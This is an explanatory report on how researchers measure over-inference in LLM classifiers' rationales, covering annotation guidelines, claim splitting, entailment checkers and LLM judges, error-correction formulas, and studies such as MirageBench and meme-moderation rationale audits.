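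With one version of the prompt, 76% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rationales for the label "serious" were about the worked example in the prompt instead of the sentence it had to classify. Such a rationale can be fluent and even correct about the example, but an annotator who looks for supporting words in the sentence being classified will find the mistake immediately.

The project's guidelines also specify in advance which inferences to allow. The Russian sentence for "My wife is smart" gets the label "adult" but not "male", because the guidelines don't let annotators infer a speaker's gender from a partner's. "I don't eat raw fish" counts as evidence that the speaker eats cooked fish. People could argue with either rule, but annotators who follow them will label such sentences consistently.

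Such rules can change many labels. Agreement (kappa) between the original labels and those under the new guidelines was 0.80 for "elderly" but 0.12 for "child". For "male" and "female", it was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian and below 0.1 in English and Chinese, because annotators had inferred gender differently. Disputed sentences were over-represented in the sample, so agreement on ordinary ones was probably higher.

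### Agreement and how to settle disagreements

Agreement among people who grade rationales depends heavily on the question:

| Study | What people judged | Annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing Is Not Knowing* | The main function of a sentence | 2 | 0.87 |
| *Seeing Is Not Knowing* | Its secondary code, including I-MIND | 2 | 0.75 |
| *I know myself better, but not really greatly* | Whether an explanation is accurate | 3 | 0.84 |
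| Wang and colleagues | Whether a rationale contradicts the evidence | 5 | 0.42 |

None of these figures measures agreement on over-inference alone. The 0.75 covers all secondary codes, of which I-MIND was a small part, so agreement on I-MIND could have been much higher or lower. The 0.84 comes from three of the study's authors, who saw the model's label and explanation alongside the text. If the explanation influenced all three in the same way, they would agree more without being more accurate. Gao and colleagues had one annotator per language, so they could not measure agreement.

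Annotators should calculate agreement before they discuss their verdicts or see a model's suggestions. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, two people independently coded 40 of the chains-of-thought. For the other 164, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed codes and a person corrected them. Kappa between the proposals and the final codes was 0.91, higher than between the two people. This figure shows how often the person accepted the model's suggestions, so the study reports it separately from agreement between annotators.

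Studies settle the remaining disagreements in different ways, and the choice affects the result. In the language study, the average student flagged 20.9% of the rationales, but only 30 of the 180 (16.7%) were flagged by a majority. The two annotators in *Seeing Is Not Knowing* discussed every disagreement until they agreed. In the *WhoSaidIt* project, a senior expert reviewed selected cases and kept the first annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

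When annotators disagree, keeping the first verdict is convenient, but it makes the result depend on who went first. For over-inference, it is more consistent to use a default like the one in *AVeriTeC* and treat a claim as unsupported if annotators can't agree that the assumption behind it is common knowledge. This will sometimes penalise a fair inference.

Discussion can correct an oversight, such as one annotator missing a supporting word, but it can't resolve a difference in standards. Of the six claims in the record above, a pragmatic annotator rejects three, for an over-inference rate of 50%. A strict annotator also rejects the claim that some of the cars belong to the newcomers, for a rate of 67%. Both followed the procedure correctly, so the researchers have to either set a standard in the codebook or report both rates.

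## How unsupported claims are counted automatically

Annotating tens of thousands of rationales by hand would take too long, so researchers automate most of the procedure. A program splits each rationale into atomic claims, checks each claim against the text and combines the verdicts into a score.

### Splitting the rationale

A language model usually splits the rationale into atomic claims. The prompt in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) requires every name, number, date, place, qualifier and modifier to appear in at least one claim, and forbids adding or dropping information. If the model dropped a word such as "deliberately", the pipeline would never check the claim about intent.

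A program can also split claims too finely. *The Warrant Gap* found that a template with fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how breaks short claims into underspecified fragments. "They have argued about it" gives no time or place, so the when and where slots would be empty. Letting the number of atomic claims depend on the content avoids this.

Splitting statements too little can instead hide unsupported claims. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring error was to leave a statement with several claims unsplit and then accept it when the text supported only some of them. For example, "New neighbours moved in and have argued with the writer about parking" might be accepted even if the text mentions only that they moved in.

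### Checking each claim

The checker receives the text and one claim, and decides whether the text supports the claim. It can be an entailment model, which is usually a small model trained only for this task, or an LLM judge, which is a general model given written instructions. To generate training data for small checkers, *ThinknCheck* (2026) instructed an LLM to decide whether the document entails the claim, "only using the facts in the document". The model writes a few steps of reasoning and then "YES" or "NO".

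A yes-or-no checker can't distinguish over-inference from contradiction, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) calls extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination, respectively. It answers "NO" both to "They have argued about it", which the text doesn't support, and to "The street is empty", which the text contradicts. A study of over-inference alone therefore needs a checker with three possible verdicts.

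Small checkers are nearly as accurate as much larger models on simple claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared several checkers on about 3,000 atomic claims, taken from biographies and labelled true or false by people. The small entailment model MiniCheck was right 83.1% of the time and GPT-4o 84.3%. Always answering "true" would have scored 57.4%.

Automatic checkers make more errors on harder material. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark, contains 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, combined three models and reached 79.5%, matching the best single model on the leaderboard in November 2026. Their system accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2%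 of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they have released its verdicts so that others can recompute the score.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so it doesn't show which kind of error the checker makes more often. One of the three models scored 77.9% when used alone, only slightly less than the full system, but it caught 66.6% of the unsupported claims. *Verify with Caution* (2025) examined two other checkers and found that each had a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the two rates on 7 of 14 datasets. On one dataset, they had the same balanced accuracy with the two rates reversed. If both checkers were used to count over-inference in the same rationales, the stricter one would find a higher rate of it.

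Strict checkers have trouble with paraphrase, which is very common in rationales. On a dataset of one-sentence summaries that heavily reword their source, Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted only 64.9% of the supported claims. The leaderboard's eleven datasets include no rationales for classification labels, so it doesn't show checkers' error rates on them.

A judge can agree with people without responding to the right thing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that simple models that used only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections of judgements. The paper proposes testing whether a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that doesn't affect what is being measured, and changes after a small edit that does. In the parking example, rewording the claim as "They have quarrelled over it" should make no difference, while adding "We had a row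 about it last night" to the text should change the verdict from "unsupported" to "supported".

### Scoring the parking rationale

The usual score is the over-inference rate:

over-inference rate = unsupported claims ÷ all claims.

As with human annotators, the rate for the parking rationale is 67% by the strict standard and 50% if the checker allows one common-sense step. It also depends on the splitting:

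| How the rationale is split | Strict | One common-sense step allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Six claims, as listed | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| The two stated facts merged into one claim | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Scarcity and competition counted separately | 5 of 7 (71%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

The rationale is the same in every row, so rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies split and judge claims the same way.

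Researchers also have to choose how to combine results from several rationales. They can pool all the claims to measure how often a claim is unsupported, or average the rationales' individual rates to measure the share of unsupported claims in a typical rationale. The results can differ when rationales vary in length. If one rationale has one unsupported claim out of two and another has one out of ten, pooling gives 17% and averaging gives 30%.

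Some pipelines instead reject the whole rationale if any claim fails. Longer rationales are then more likely to be rejected by mistake, just as they are more likely to contain an unsupported claim. If a checker wrongly rejected one supported claim in ten and its errors were independent, it would reject about 47% of rationales with six supported claims. *AtomCite* (2026), which verifies citations in long documents, found a smaller effect of this kind, with accuracy falling by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points when claims were split more finely and every part had to pass. *DecMetrics* (2025) also reports a slight loss, and suggests that some of the extra claims are inessential and hard to verify.

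Splitting can still be useful despite these results. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that it helped when each part came with its own matching evidence and reliable verdicts, but could be useless or harmful otherwise. If the score is the share of claims that are unsupported, a single false alarm changes it by one claim instead of failing the whole rationale. The score is still biased if the checker makes more errors in one direction than in the other.

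### Correcting for the judge's errors

Researchers can correct this bias if they know two things about the judge: its detection rate (the share of unsupported claims that it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of supported claims that it flags). The flagged claims are a mixture of the two:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

Solving for the true rate gives

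true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose a judge has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and flags 45% of the claims. The true rate of unsupported claims is then (0.45 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5, so the uncorrected figure is five points too low. The uncorrected figure can also be too high. If only 10% of the claims were unsupported, the same judge would flag 17%, because most claims would be supported and it would wrongly flag some of them. For this judge, the uncorrected figure is too high whenever the true rate is below one third.

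The formula comes from 1978 work on imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. People have to label a sample of claims to measure those rates. With 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims in that sample, the variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.57 for the true rate in the example, however many claims the judge grades. The real interval would be wider, because claims from the same rationale are not independent.

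Labelling 200 randomly chosen claims by hand, without a judge, would give almost the same interval. A judge of this quality therefore saves little human work if the only aim is to estimate the overall rate, although it can still show which claims to look at. In a comparison of chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to do so on an easier benchmark.

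The correction fails when the judge is weak or when researchers apply error rates measured on one model's output to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. The formula divides by the difference between the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, which was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies every error. One comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

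Even a small difference in a judge's error rates between two systems can make an improvement look like a loss. In a calculation in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version of a system is actually two percentage points better, but the judge recognises good output from the new version three points less often. The judge's scores then show a loss of 0.25 points. A judge could likewise catch fewer invented claims in the rationales of a model that writes more smoothly, which would make that model look better grounded than it is. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting them.

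### MirageBench: claims about users

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) counted over-inference on a large scale in a related task, where a model writes about a user. Their benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 fictional people, each with a profile of 15 attributes, but the model gets only three facts about each person. For example, it might be told that the user is a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over some coffee.

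Twelve models then carried out six tasks for each person. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims from the responses and sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a fact | The user enjoys rock climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | Someone still watching anime at 4 a.m. may be a night owl | 32.5% |
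| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | A software engineer's apartment is modern and functional | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | The climber wants a partner who shares a passion for adventure | 31.1% |

Over-inference, which combines stereotypes and fabrications, averaged 41.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate (35.1%) and Qwen3-8B the highest (48.7%). This is the more lenient way of counting, the one that gives three in six for the parking rationale, because it doesn't count reasonable claims as unsupported. Including them would raise the average to 74.1%.

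The models over-inferred more about the 50 people who fitted stereotypes than about the 50 who defied them (44.8% against 37.0%). This was true of all 12 models.

To check the judge, one person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing its verdicts. The labels and verdicts agreed well on the four classes (kappa 0.86) and on whether a claim was over-inference (kappa 0.90). Because there was only one annotator, the check can't show how well people would agree with each other. The annotator also worked from claims the judge had already extracted, so the check doesn't cover how well the judge splits rationales into claims.

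The judge was somewhat more lenient than the annotator. The sample contained 100 claims from each of the judge's classes. The annotator counted as over-inference 14 of those the judge had called reasonable, 94 of the stereotypes, all of the fabrications and none of the grounded claims. Weighting these results by the average share of each class gives

0.325 × 0.14 + 0.105 × 0.94 + 0.311 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

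so the average over-inference rate would be about 45.5% by the annotator's standard. Skipping the weighting and putting the error rates from the balanced sample straight into the correction formula would give 42.7%, because the sample has too few reasonable claims, the class where the judge missed most.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether models can count their own unsupported claims. After each response, the model had to list its claims about the user and classify them. Models that reported the least over-inference tended to have the most according to the judge. The rank correlation was −0.60, but the 95% interval, from −0.90 to 0.06, includes zero, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

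Two older or smaller models account for much of the correlation. Qwen3-8B had a self-reported rate of 13.0% and a judged rate of 48.7%, while GPT-4o mini had rates of 20.1% and 45.1%. Among the other ten models, the correlation is only −0.33. The evidence for a reversal is therefore weak, but self-reports are clearly unsuitable for comparing models. Kimi K2.5, for instance, had a self-reported rate of 58.2% and a judged rate of 43.1%, which suggests that it applied a stricter standard to itself than Qwen3-8B did.

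Self-reports were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. When the judge found an above-median rate in one response and a below-median rate in another, the probability that the model had also reported a higher rate for the first was between 0.58 and 0.83, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance.

Part of the disagreement may come from how responses are split into claims. GPT-5.5 found an average of 34 claims in each of its own responses, while the judge found 12. Sun and colleagues argue that rates, unlike counts, are stable when the splitting changes, but the parking example shows that rates can change too.

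In a small pilot with two of the fictional people, models also kept a written memory of the user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after one user mentioned visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Some accumulation was expected because the models were instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them.

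### Why these rates don't apply to classifiers

It would be wrong to conclude from MirageBench that about 40% of the claims in a classifier's rationale are unsupported. Its tasks ask for imagination. Nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts about work, climbing and a cat without making something up, and a convincing letter of recommendation needs achievements that the facts don't supply. The over-inference rates follow this pattern:

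| Task | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27.0% |

(The abstract gives the upper end of this range as 59%.) The judge also counted claims as fabrications when only the request implied them. If the user asked for a weekend itinerary, "the user is planning a weekend trip" was a fabrication unless one of the three facts mentioned travel. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could reasonably infer and explain why, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect.

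A classifier is supposed to explain its label from the text it was given, which seems closer to listing inferences than to describing an apartment. But the rationale is free text, and Alansari and Luqman note that models hallucinate more when they write freely than when they choose from fixed options, as they do for the label. A two-sentence post may also contain less information than three facts about a user. The rate for classifiers could be well below 40% or, for very short texts, above it, and only a count on classifiers' own rationales would show which.

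### Grading by fixed questions

A judge can answer a fixed list of questions about the whole explanation instead of counting claims. Zhu and colleagues, the source of the term "epistemic overreach", used this method to audit explanations of personal sensor data. They selected days when a student was unusually inactive, slept unusually little or reported an unusually low mood. Three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano) then explained what might have caused the change, using data from that day and the two days before it.

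This produced 14,922 explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each one with the data the model had received and answered 16 yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers when the prompt didn't tell models to stay within the evidence. The ranges cover three collections of student data.

| Group | One of the questions, in short | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (3 questions) | Does the explanation treat a coincidence as a cause? | 29.5–39.4% |
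| Confidence (3) | Does it present speculation as established? | 23.2–26.3% |
| Diagnosis (3) | Does it infer a psychological state without direct support? | 16.7–22.0% |
| Missing context (3) | Does it treat missing data as a sign that nothing happened? | 1.7–3.5% |
| Timing (4) | Does a later event contribute to an earlier one? | Almost none |

Models usually described the unusual day correctly and in the right order, then added a cause such as stress or fatigue. A single overall rate would not have shown this pattern. Causes were still ungrounded when hedged, as in "may suggest stress".

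The overall score was the share of all 16 questions answered "yes", which averaged 0.139 to 0.168, or slightly more than two questions per explanation. This is not an over-inference rate, because an explanation with ten invented causes can score the same as an explanation with one, and a single claim about a student's anxiety can produce a "yes" to questions about causes, confidence and diagnosis. The score also depends on which questions are included. Without the four on timing, the same explanations would score a third higher.

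The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 explanations, but the published figures compare them with each other and not with the judge, so they don't provide the detection and false-alarm rates needed to correct the scores. The two researchers agreed on whether there was any overreach in 75.0% of the explanations, and on an average of 86.3% of the answers to individual questions. Because most answers were "no", much of the agreement on individual questions could be due to chance. If both had answered "yes" 15% of the time, they would have agreed on 74.5% by chance alone, and kappa would be about 0.46.

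The questions would have to change for classifiers' rationales. The timing questions would rarely matter for a text like the parking example, and none of the 16 specifically covers competition or contact between people. Suitable questions might be "Does the rationale state a purpose that the text doesn't give?" and "Does it describe contact that the text doesn't mention?"

### Costs and blind spots

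| Method | What it detects | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small checker | Individual unsupported claims | Very low | May pass many unsupported claims despite good overall accuracy |
| LLM judge, claim by claim | Individual unsupported claims, by a standard set in the prompt | Moderate to high | May find an invention plausible for the same reason as the model that wrote it |
| Fixed questions | Kinds of overreach in a whole rationale | One judge call per rationale | Kinds that no question covers, and the number of claims |
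| Self-audit | The worse responses of one model | One more call to that model | Differences in strictness between models |
| Repeated sampling | Claims that change from one attempt to the next | Several rationales per text | Inventions that recur every time |
| Wording of the rationale | Labels that are likely to be wrong | Almost none | Inventions stated plainly |

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracy was practically the same (73.3% and 73.8%), but Jev cost about $0.05 per 1,000 claims and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93. Checking 10,000 rationales with six claims each would therefore cost about $3 with Jev and $536 with GPT-6 Astra.

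Jev, the cheaper model, accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a company that sells chatbots, also tried using GPT-6 Astra only for claims where Jev's confidence was low. This cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims and was about as accurate overall as GPT-6 Astra alone, but it accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Sending the same share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence did little to identify its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra was instructed not to write out any reasoning, and it might have caught more unsupported claims with a different prompt.

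Methods that don't consult the text are the least suited to detecting over-inference. Repeated sampling looks for claims that differ between attempts, and Alansari and Luqman warn that it struggles with subtle errors. A model that associates crowded streets with quarrels may invent a quarrel in every attempt, which leaves no difference to detect. Other methods use the model's uncertainty, and they often fail when the model is confidently wrong.

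The wording of a rationale is an easily checked sign of a different problem, wrong labels. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), one of the few direct studies of classifiers, examined rationales for labels given to classroom conversations. Rationales for correct labels more often cited observable evidence and gave explicit reasons, while those for wrong labels more often used speculative or self-referential language. This can help to select labels for human review, but it doesn't count unsupported claims. The parking rationale contains no "perhaps" or "might", so a program that looked for speculative words would not flag it.

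## Effects on labels and on readers

If a model outputs "conflict" for the parking text and its rationale says that the households have argued, it is tempting to blame the label on the invented argument. But the claim may have had no effect on the label. Three different cases look almost the same to someone reading the output:

| Case | Example | What would happen without the claim |
|---|---|---|
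| The claim produces a wrong label | The model writes "they have argued about it" in its chain-of-thought, then outputs "conflict" | The model would output "neither" |
| The claim accompanies a right label | The text also says that a newcomer squeezed glue into the writer's lock. The model mentions the glue, adds that the households have argued, and outputs "conflict" | The model would still output "conflict" because of the glue |
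| The claim comes after the label | The model outputs "conflict", then explains that the households have argued | The label would be the same, right or wrong |

Removing an invented argument from a rationale corrects a wrong label only if the argument led the model to that label. If the model chose the label before inventing the argument, a better-grounded rationale leaves the label wrong. If the label is right, a developer who measures only accuracy won't notice the invented argument. In all three cases, the rationale misinforms the reader about what the text says.

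An unsupported claim can also lead to a correct label. If the model based its label on the invented argument instead of the glue, the label would be right by luck, and the model would probably mislabel a similar text without the glue.

### How to tell the cases apart

Researchers can't separate these cases by reading the output. They have to change the rationale and see whether the label changes:

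1. Let the model write its chain-of-thought, stop it before the label, and record the probability of each label.
2. Delete the invented claim and any later sentence that depends on it, then record the probabilities again.
3. Restore the original and delete a supported claim of similar length instead, to see how much any deletion matters.
4. Compare the labels with the one people chose.

If *T* is the text, *R* the chain-of-thought and *c* the invented claim, then

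effect of *c* = P(conflict | *T*, *R*) − P(conflict | *T*, *R* without *c*).

Suppose a model gives "conflict" a probability of 0.9 with the invented argument and 0.2 when that argument is deleted, while deleting a supported claim hardly changes the probability. If people chose "neither", the invented argument produced a wrong label. If the probability stays at 0.9 without the argument, the argument made no difference on its own, but it could still have mattered together with other sentences, such as one saying that tension was growing on the street. The model may also have given "conflict" a high probability before it wrote anything, as in the experiments by Cox and colleagues.

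When a model gives its label before its explanation, the request for an explanation might still affect the label. Researchers can test for this by comparing the labels the model gives with and without the request.

In a related intervention, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025, *Reasoning's Razor*) cut models' reasoning short after each token and measured the probability of each label at that point. The models were judging whether prompts and answers were safe, and whether answers were faithful to a reference text. For one safe prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on.

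The average probability also rose steadily for the texts that the models wrongly flagged. Part of that rise is due to the researchers selecting texts for which the probability ended up high. The experiment is good evidence that what a model writes can change its label, but it doesn't show which sentence was responsible or whether that sentence was unsupported.

### Accuracy can rise while grounding falls

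*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, a study of image-and-text moderation by Wang and colleagues, most clearly shows models giving correct labels with rationales that add unsupported claims. The models had to decide whether memes from four datasets were harmful. The datasets are about COVID-19 (Harm-C), US politics (Harm-P), misogyny (MAMI) and the LGBTQ+ Pride movement (PrideMM). The main comparison covers two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, each with eight methods of producing a rationale and a verdict.

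The visual evidence score is the average share of visual facts in a rationale that the image supports. The safety attribution score measures whether the rationale gives an acceptable account of why the meme is harmful or harmless. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model on Harm-C, in percent:

| Method | What it does | Accuracy | Visual evidence | Safety attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
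| Direct prompt | Describes the meme, explains, gives a verdict | 60.5 | 69.1 | 87.5 |
| U-CoT+ | Turns the meme into text, then reasons about the text | 72.6 | 59.1 | 87.3 |
| MIND | Derives rules from similar memes, then holds a debate | 68.6 | 55.6 | 82.9 |
| ALARM | Learns cues from unambiguous memes | 66.4 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Visual CoT | Zooms in on one region | 63.8 | 70.4 | 86.1 |
| DyFo | Searches the image for relevant details | 63.3 | 67.2 | 87.4 |
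| ZoomEye | Explores smaller and smaller parts of the image | 61.3 | 56.8 | 83.8 |
| DeepEyes | Zooms in after training by trial and error | 75.4 | 66.0 | 80.3 |

U-CoT+ was 12.1 points more accurate than the direct prompt, but its visual evidence score was 10 points lower. Across both models and all four datasets, the direct prompt was less accurate than the other methods in 47 of 56 comparisons, and in 41 of those 47 it had the higher visual evidence score. Many of the differences were only a point or two.

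The scores don't establish whether the unsupported details improved the labels, because Wang and colleagues did not remove those details and rerun the models. A method may help the model decide and separately lead it to describe more things, some of them wrongly.

Two of their examples show how hard it is to tell whether a mistake in a rationale affected the label. In one, a meme presents a bottle of bleach as medicine that kills the virus. A model mistook the bleach for cough drops and called the meme harmless. In the other, the model mistook a spray bottle for hand sanitizer but correctly called the meme harmful, because the harm was in the caption. Only the first mistake seems to have changed the label, but confirming either impression would require rerunning the model with the mistake corrected. Both mistakes also misread the image rather than add claims that it leaves open.

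### Inventing harm and missing it

The safety attribution score combines three kinds of error, and Wang and colleagues counted them only in rationales without visual mistakes:

| Error | Correct label | Model's label | Fault in the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-flagging | Harmless | Harmful | Invents a reason why the meme is harmful |
| Under-flagging | Harmful | Harmless | Explains the harm away |
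| Misattribution | Harmful | Harmful | Names the wrong target, kind of harm or stance |

The score is

1 − (over-flagging rate + under-flagging rate + misattribution rate) ÷ 3.

The study counts invented harm as over-flagging only when the label is wrong, so a high over-flagging rate is not evidence that invented harm *causes* wrong labels. Under-flagging also requires a wrong label. When the label is right, the study calls the error misattribution, which can be frequent. With the direct prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a misattribution rate of 14.3% on Harm-C and 45.1% on PrideMM.

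Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to inventing harm than to overlooking it. The detailed results for three further models mostly support this conclusion, with over-flagging more common than under-flagging in 51 of 72 combinations of model, method and dataset. On the misogyny memes, however, over-flagging was more common in only 6 of 18 combinations.

The comparison also depends on what the LLM judge counted. Its instructions were to count under-flagging only if the rationale mentioned something clearly harmful and then excused it. The study therefore compares invented harm with excused harm, and leaves out rationales that never mention the harm, which account for much of what people would call missing harm. The judge was also lenient about over-flagging, which it counted only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful interpretation.

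### Whether reasoning improves labels

If writing out reasons usually led models astray, asking for them should make labels worse. The evidence on text classification is mixed. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared direct answers with six reasoning strategies, using nine models and five datasets. They scored the labels by F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall (the share of cases that should get a label and do). The table compares direct answers with ordinary step-by-step reasoning for five of the models:

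| Model | News topics: direct | News topics: step by step | Sarcasm: direct | Sarcasm: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 53.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 | 84.7 | 67.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 83.9 | 32.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 81.5 | 62.1 | 52.2 |

Across nine models and five datasets, step-by-step reasoning raised F1 in 26 of 45 combinations. Guo and colleagues report a typical gain of 1% to 3% from simple reasoning for the larger models. More elaborate strategies often worsened performance. When GPT-4o mini explored a branching tree of possible thoughts, its score on news topics fell from 82.8 to 48.0.

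The largest gains were on irony and sarcasm, where the label depends on what the writer means, but some of these gains started from very low accuracy. Gemma 3 4B correctly labelled 28.6% of the tweets in the sarcasm dataset when it answered directly, much worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, and 50.1% when it reasoned first. A score as low as 28.6% requires a strong bias towards one answer, presumably "sarcastic". A model can evidently read too much into a text even when it gives no reasons, and reasoning first may sometimes reduce this.

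Chegini and colleagues also found that reasoning usually improved accuracy. In one comparison with a Llama model, 1,095 safe texts were false alarms without reasoning, and reasoning corrected 705 of them while creating 63 new ones. (This covers safe texts only, so it leaves out any harmful texts that reasoning caused the model to miss.)

The result reverses when false alarms must be very rare. A moderation service that accepts at most one false alarm per 100 safe texts would flag only texts that the model rates as very likely to be unsafe. At that limit, a Llama model trained for safety classification caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning had pushed most probabilities close to 0 or 1, so false alarms scored about as high as correct warnings, and no threshold could separate them well.

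In one exception, on a set of questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, at the same limit on false alarms.

Over-inference may be one reason for this overconfidence, but that is a guess, because neither Chegini and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues checked whether the texts supported the reasoning.

### Labels that models assign too freely

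Models can assign interpretive labels too often even when they write no rationale. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026) tested five models on posts from the 2024 US presidential election. The models had to recognise six kinds of hostile rhetoric, such as presenting a group as a threat or blaming it for social problems. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an average precision of 0.70 and an average recall of 0.93.

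In 600 decisions, Qwen3-14B assigned 104 labels that people had rejected and missed 18 that they had accepted, according to error counts reconstructed from the published figures. It overused "boundary construction" (drawing a line between "us" and "them") most, applying it to all 42 posts that people had given the label and to 24 of the 58 that they had not. The other four models had even lower precision, from 0.44 to 0.61, and their recall was at least 0.94.

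Gerard and colleagues used GPT-5 to find enough likely examples of each kind of rhetoric for the test, so the test posts were not typical. In the full collection of 2.86 million posts, Qwen3-14B assigned each label to at most about 3% of posts on every platform, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary posts must be far lower than in the test.

A study of moral values gives a more favourable picture of the same tendency. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, had three models mark which of five moral concerns, such as care or loyalty, a text expressed. They compared the models with nearly 700 annotators:

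| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Misses (share of texts with the value that they left unmarked) | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| False alarms (share of texts without the value that they marked) | 16.1% | 10.1% |

The models lowered the miss rate by far more percentage points than they raised the false-alarm rate. At these average rates, they make fewer errors in total only if more than about 15% of the texts express the value.

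The two studies also define the correct label differently. Gerard and colleagues treated the settled human verdict as correct. Skorski and Landowska estimated the correct label with a statistical model that weighed each annotator's reliability and counted the language model as one more annotator. Their news excerpts averaged only 1.3 human annotations each, so the language model's own answer may have considerably influenced the standard used to judge it. An expert also reviewed selected posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models in most cases.

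Some of the human annotators' misses may have been due to deliberate caution. The training guidelines for one group warned against "unfounded speculation about authorial intent", which is very close to over-inference.

Neither study shows that rationales caused the extra labels, because both prompts asked for labels alone. Skorski and Landowska print a few examples in which Claude Sonnet 4 lists reasons after its labels. One post asks whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator" and complains that France did little for earlier uprisings. Claude labeled it as expressing care and explained that the post suggests intervening to protect people. The post doesn't mention protecting anyone, so the explanation arguably goes too far, but it can't have caused the label because it came afterward.

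### Matching labels with different grounds

A correct label can also rest on reasons that people would not have given. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the human majority on 88% to 89% of the labels.

For some scenarios, annotators and models also selected the principles behind a verdict, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in at least one. If one annotator picks harm and honesty and another picks only harm, the overlap is 0.5. For everyday moral judgements, the average overlap was 0.420 between two people and 0.350 between a person and a model.

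The models therefore differed from people slightly more than people differed from each other, though the 0.350 includes four weaker open models. The overlap among the three leading models was much higher, at 0.687. If models tend to favour the same grounds, agreement between a classifier and an LLM judge is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. The study can't measure over-inference directly, because a list of principles can't contain an invented event.

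### Wording that predicts a wrong label

The classroom study *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* found a link between speculative wording and wrong labels. It collected 30,300 labels with rationales from four models asked to identify teaching moves, such as pressing a student for reasons. Faulty rationales were five times as likely to use hedging words such as "might" or "could", and twice as likely to use words such as "think" or "realize". For most teaching moves, shorter rationales were more often correct.

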